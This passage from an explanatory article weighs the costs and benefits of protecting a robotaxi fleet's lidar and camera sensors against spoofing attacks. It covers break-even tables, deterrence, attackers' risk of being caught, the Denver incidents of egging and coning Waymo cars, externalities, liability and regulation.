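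| 40 | $20,000 | 50% | $2 million | $4 million | +$2 million |
| 40 | $20,000 | 3% | $2 million | $0.24 million | −$1.76 million |
| 100 | $20,000 | 50% | $5 million | $10 million | +$8 million |

The manufacturer spends four times as much as ten attackers combined, the same as 40, and less than half as much as 100. These ratios don't determine whether the protection is worth buying. In the third row, the defender spends four times as much as the attackers and still has a net gain of $3 million. In the fifth row, the two sides spend the same amount, and the defender wastes most of what it spends.

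At a loss of $20,000 per attack, a protection that stops half of all attacks breaks even at 200 attacks, or one for every 500 vehicles. If a single attack could cause a fatal crash with a loss of $5 million, halving that expected loss would be worth $2.5 million, so one such attack over the fleet's lifetime would justify the expense. The result therefore depends heavily on rare, severe crashes, whose frequency is hard to estimate.

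The 37% guide gives a similar answer. At $20,000 per attack, ten attackers would cause a total loss of $2 million, so the defender could spend up to about $740,000 on protection. Spending $2 million would at best break even, and only if the protection stopped every attack. With 40 attackers, the total loss is $8 million and the spending limit is nearly $3 million.

The share of attacks stopped depends on the attack method as well as the protection. The fifth row uses the 3% reduction in injection attacks from the pulse fingerprinting tests described earlier, but the same tests showed a 63% reduction in removal attacks. If fingerprinting stopped 63% of the 40 attackers' attempts, it would prevent about $5 million of losses instead of $240,000. Those percentages measure what detectors reported, not how vehicles behaved, so they can't predict the savings for a real fleet.

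The table also leaves out attackers whom the protection deters. Without protection, an attacker spends $5,000 per successful attack. Stopping half of the attacks raises that to $10,000, and stopping 90% raises it to $50,000. Someone who expected to gain $8,000 per success would then have no reason to start, and the manufacturer would avoid the loss from all of that person's attacks. Willemson lists this rise in the attacker's costs among the effects that the Gordon and Loeb model omits.

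### Why the price of the car is the wrong comparison

To show that attackers have the advantage, people often compare the price of an attacker's device with the price of the vehicle it targets. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) reported that equipment costing less than $60 could blind or deceive a camera and a lidar in the laboratory. If the target were a $150,000 robotaxi, it would cost more than 2,500 times as much as the equipment.

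That ratio compares two amounts that neither side has to spend. The owner bought the robotaxi to carry passengers, not to resist attacks, and most attacks wouldn't destroy it. A false obstacle that held it up for ten minutes might cost a few fares. An attack that hid a pedestrian could lead to a death and a suspension of the whole service, which would cost much more than the vehicle. The car's price can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the loss.

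The $60 is also only part of the attacker's spending, because it excludes the researchers' time and the work of making a laboratory attack succeed on a road. The equipment for the lidar road tests described earlier cost more than 200 times as much.

The attacker can choose any car, so the manufacturer has to protect all 100,000, which costs $2 million at $20 each. That total should be compared with everything the attackers spend and the losses that the protection prevents. Comparing the $60 device with the $20 protection would also be misleading, because it would make the defender look better off than it is.

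### When the protection costs more or less than $20

The $20 might be the manufacturer's share of a fixed cost, such as writing and testing software. A program that costs $2 million to develop adds $20 to the cost of each of 100,000 cars, but only $2 to each of a million. A larger fleet also gives attackers more targets, so both sides can spread their development costs. But the manufacturer can send an update to every car at once, while the attacker still has to go to the site of each attack.

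A new sensor can't reach existing cars that way. Replacing the sensor in every car would be expensive, so the manufacturer might wait for old cars to leave the road. But if a tenth of the original fleet left each year, half would still be in use after five years. Sato and colleagues tested attacks on an older lidar because some self-driving vehicles may continue to use such models. Attackers who could recognise the older cars would target them, so protecting half of the fleet might stop far fewer than half of the attacks.

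Some protection costs almost nothing extra. A buyer who needs pulse fingerprinting to prevent accidental interference, its original purpose, has already paid for it. For that buyer, even the fifth row of the table would show a small gain instead of a loss. The manufacturer would still have to pay for any improvements aimed at deliberate attackers.

### Have attackers outside research tried it?

The number of attackers is probably the hardest figure in the example to estimate. It isn't clear whether anyone has maliciously spoofed a road vehicle's lidar or camera. The survey of physical lidar attacks by Sato and colleagues contains only researchers' experiments. A brief attack could be mistaken for a sensor fault or a software error, so public reports may undercount attempts.

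People have also interfered with self-driving cars by simpler means. According to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), a man in Denver has repeatedly trapped Waymo robotaxis behind traffic cones, thrown eggs at them and left. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the incidents began in September 2026, when Waymo started its driverless service in the city.

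Better sensors wouldn't prevent this, because a traffic cone is a real obstacle and a car that detects it and stops is working as designed. The attack also needs no laboratory and costs little more than a carton of eggs. RAND's feasibility study found a similar preference for ordinary methods in military settings.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful along the whole border as along half of it, because attackers can concentrate on the gap. Similarly, someone who only wants to stop robotaxis can get around the protection by using traffic cones. In the fourth row of the fleet example, the protection stops 200 attacks and prevents $4 million of losses. If attackers carried out half of those attacks by simpler means and caused the same loss per attack, the protection would prevent only $2 million of losses, which is what it costs.

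Simpler sabotage can't replace every sensor attack. Cones don't make a car miss a pedestrian, and they are obvious. An attacker who wanted a crash to look like the car's own mistake would have more reason to pay for a sensor attack. Such attackers are probably rarer than vandals, but each could cause much greater losses.

### The risk of being caught

An attacker who wants to fool a car's sensors has to be nearby or leave something at the scene, unlike a hacker, who can break into a company's network from another country. Military jammers have a similar problem, but *Electronic and Information Warfare* notes an exception for satellite uplinks. A jammer can often attack these with a narrow beam at modest power from a hidden place, and being easy to hide lowers the real cost of an attack.

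Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an attacker has a 2% chance of being caught in each attack and would be fined $250,000 if caught. The expected fine is $5,000 per attack, as much as the attacker in the fleet example spends on everything else. Over ten attacks, the chance of being caught at least once is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

This risk falls on the attacker and adds nothing to the price of the car, but it depends on the police and the courts. In Denver, Stumpf reports, the police suspect one man of about 30 incidents but aren't sure they can charge him with a crime. A state or a well-funded criminal group might also accept the risk, or pay somebody else to take it.

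### Who bears the loss?

The fleet example includes everyone's losses, but a manufacturer may count only its own. Suppose a protection costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of losses, of which the manufacturer would bear $1 million and pedestrians, passengers and other drivers the rest. The manufacturer would spend $2 million to save itself $1 million, so it has a financial reason not to buy the protection, even though society as a whole would gain $2 million.

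Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities can make it rational for private firms to spend too little on cybersecurity. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou suggest including losses to customers and partners when calculating how much to spend. This brings spending closer to the best level for society, but the manufacturer still needs a reason to include those losses.

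Liability could give the manufacturer a reason to protect its cars' sensors. If courts made it pay for half of the losses in this example, it would break even on the protection, and if they made it pay for more than half, it would save money. Insurance could have a similar effect if insurers charged less for cars with better-protected sensors.

Regulators could also require the protection directly. The US road safety regulator is updating its federal vehicle standards to accommodate driverless cars, Bode reported in September 2026 on Techdirt, a technology news site often critical of the industry. The older standards apply until the update is complete. Companies that want a two-year exemption certify their own compliance with the rules, and the regulator is investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis violated them. That investigation concerns general safety standards, not deliberate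 attacks on sensors. Self-certification would be a weak safeguard against such attacks, because manufacturers would judge how much protection is enough while bearing only part of the loss.
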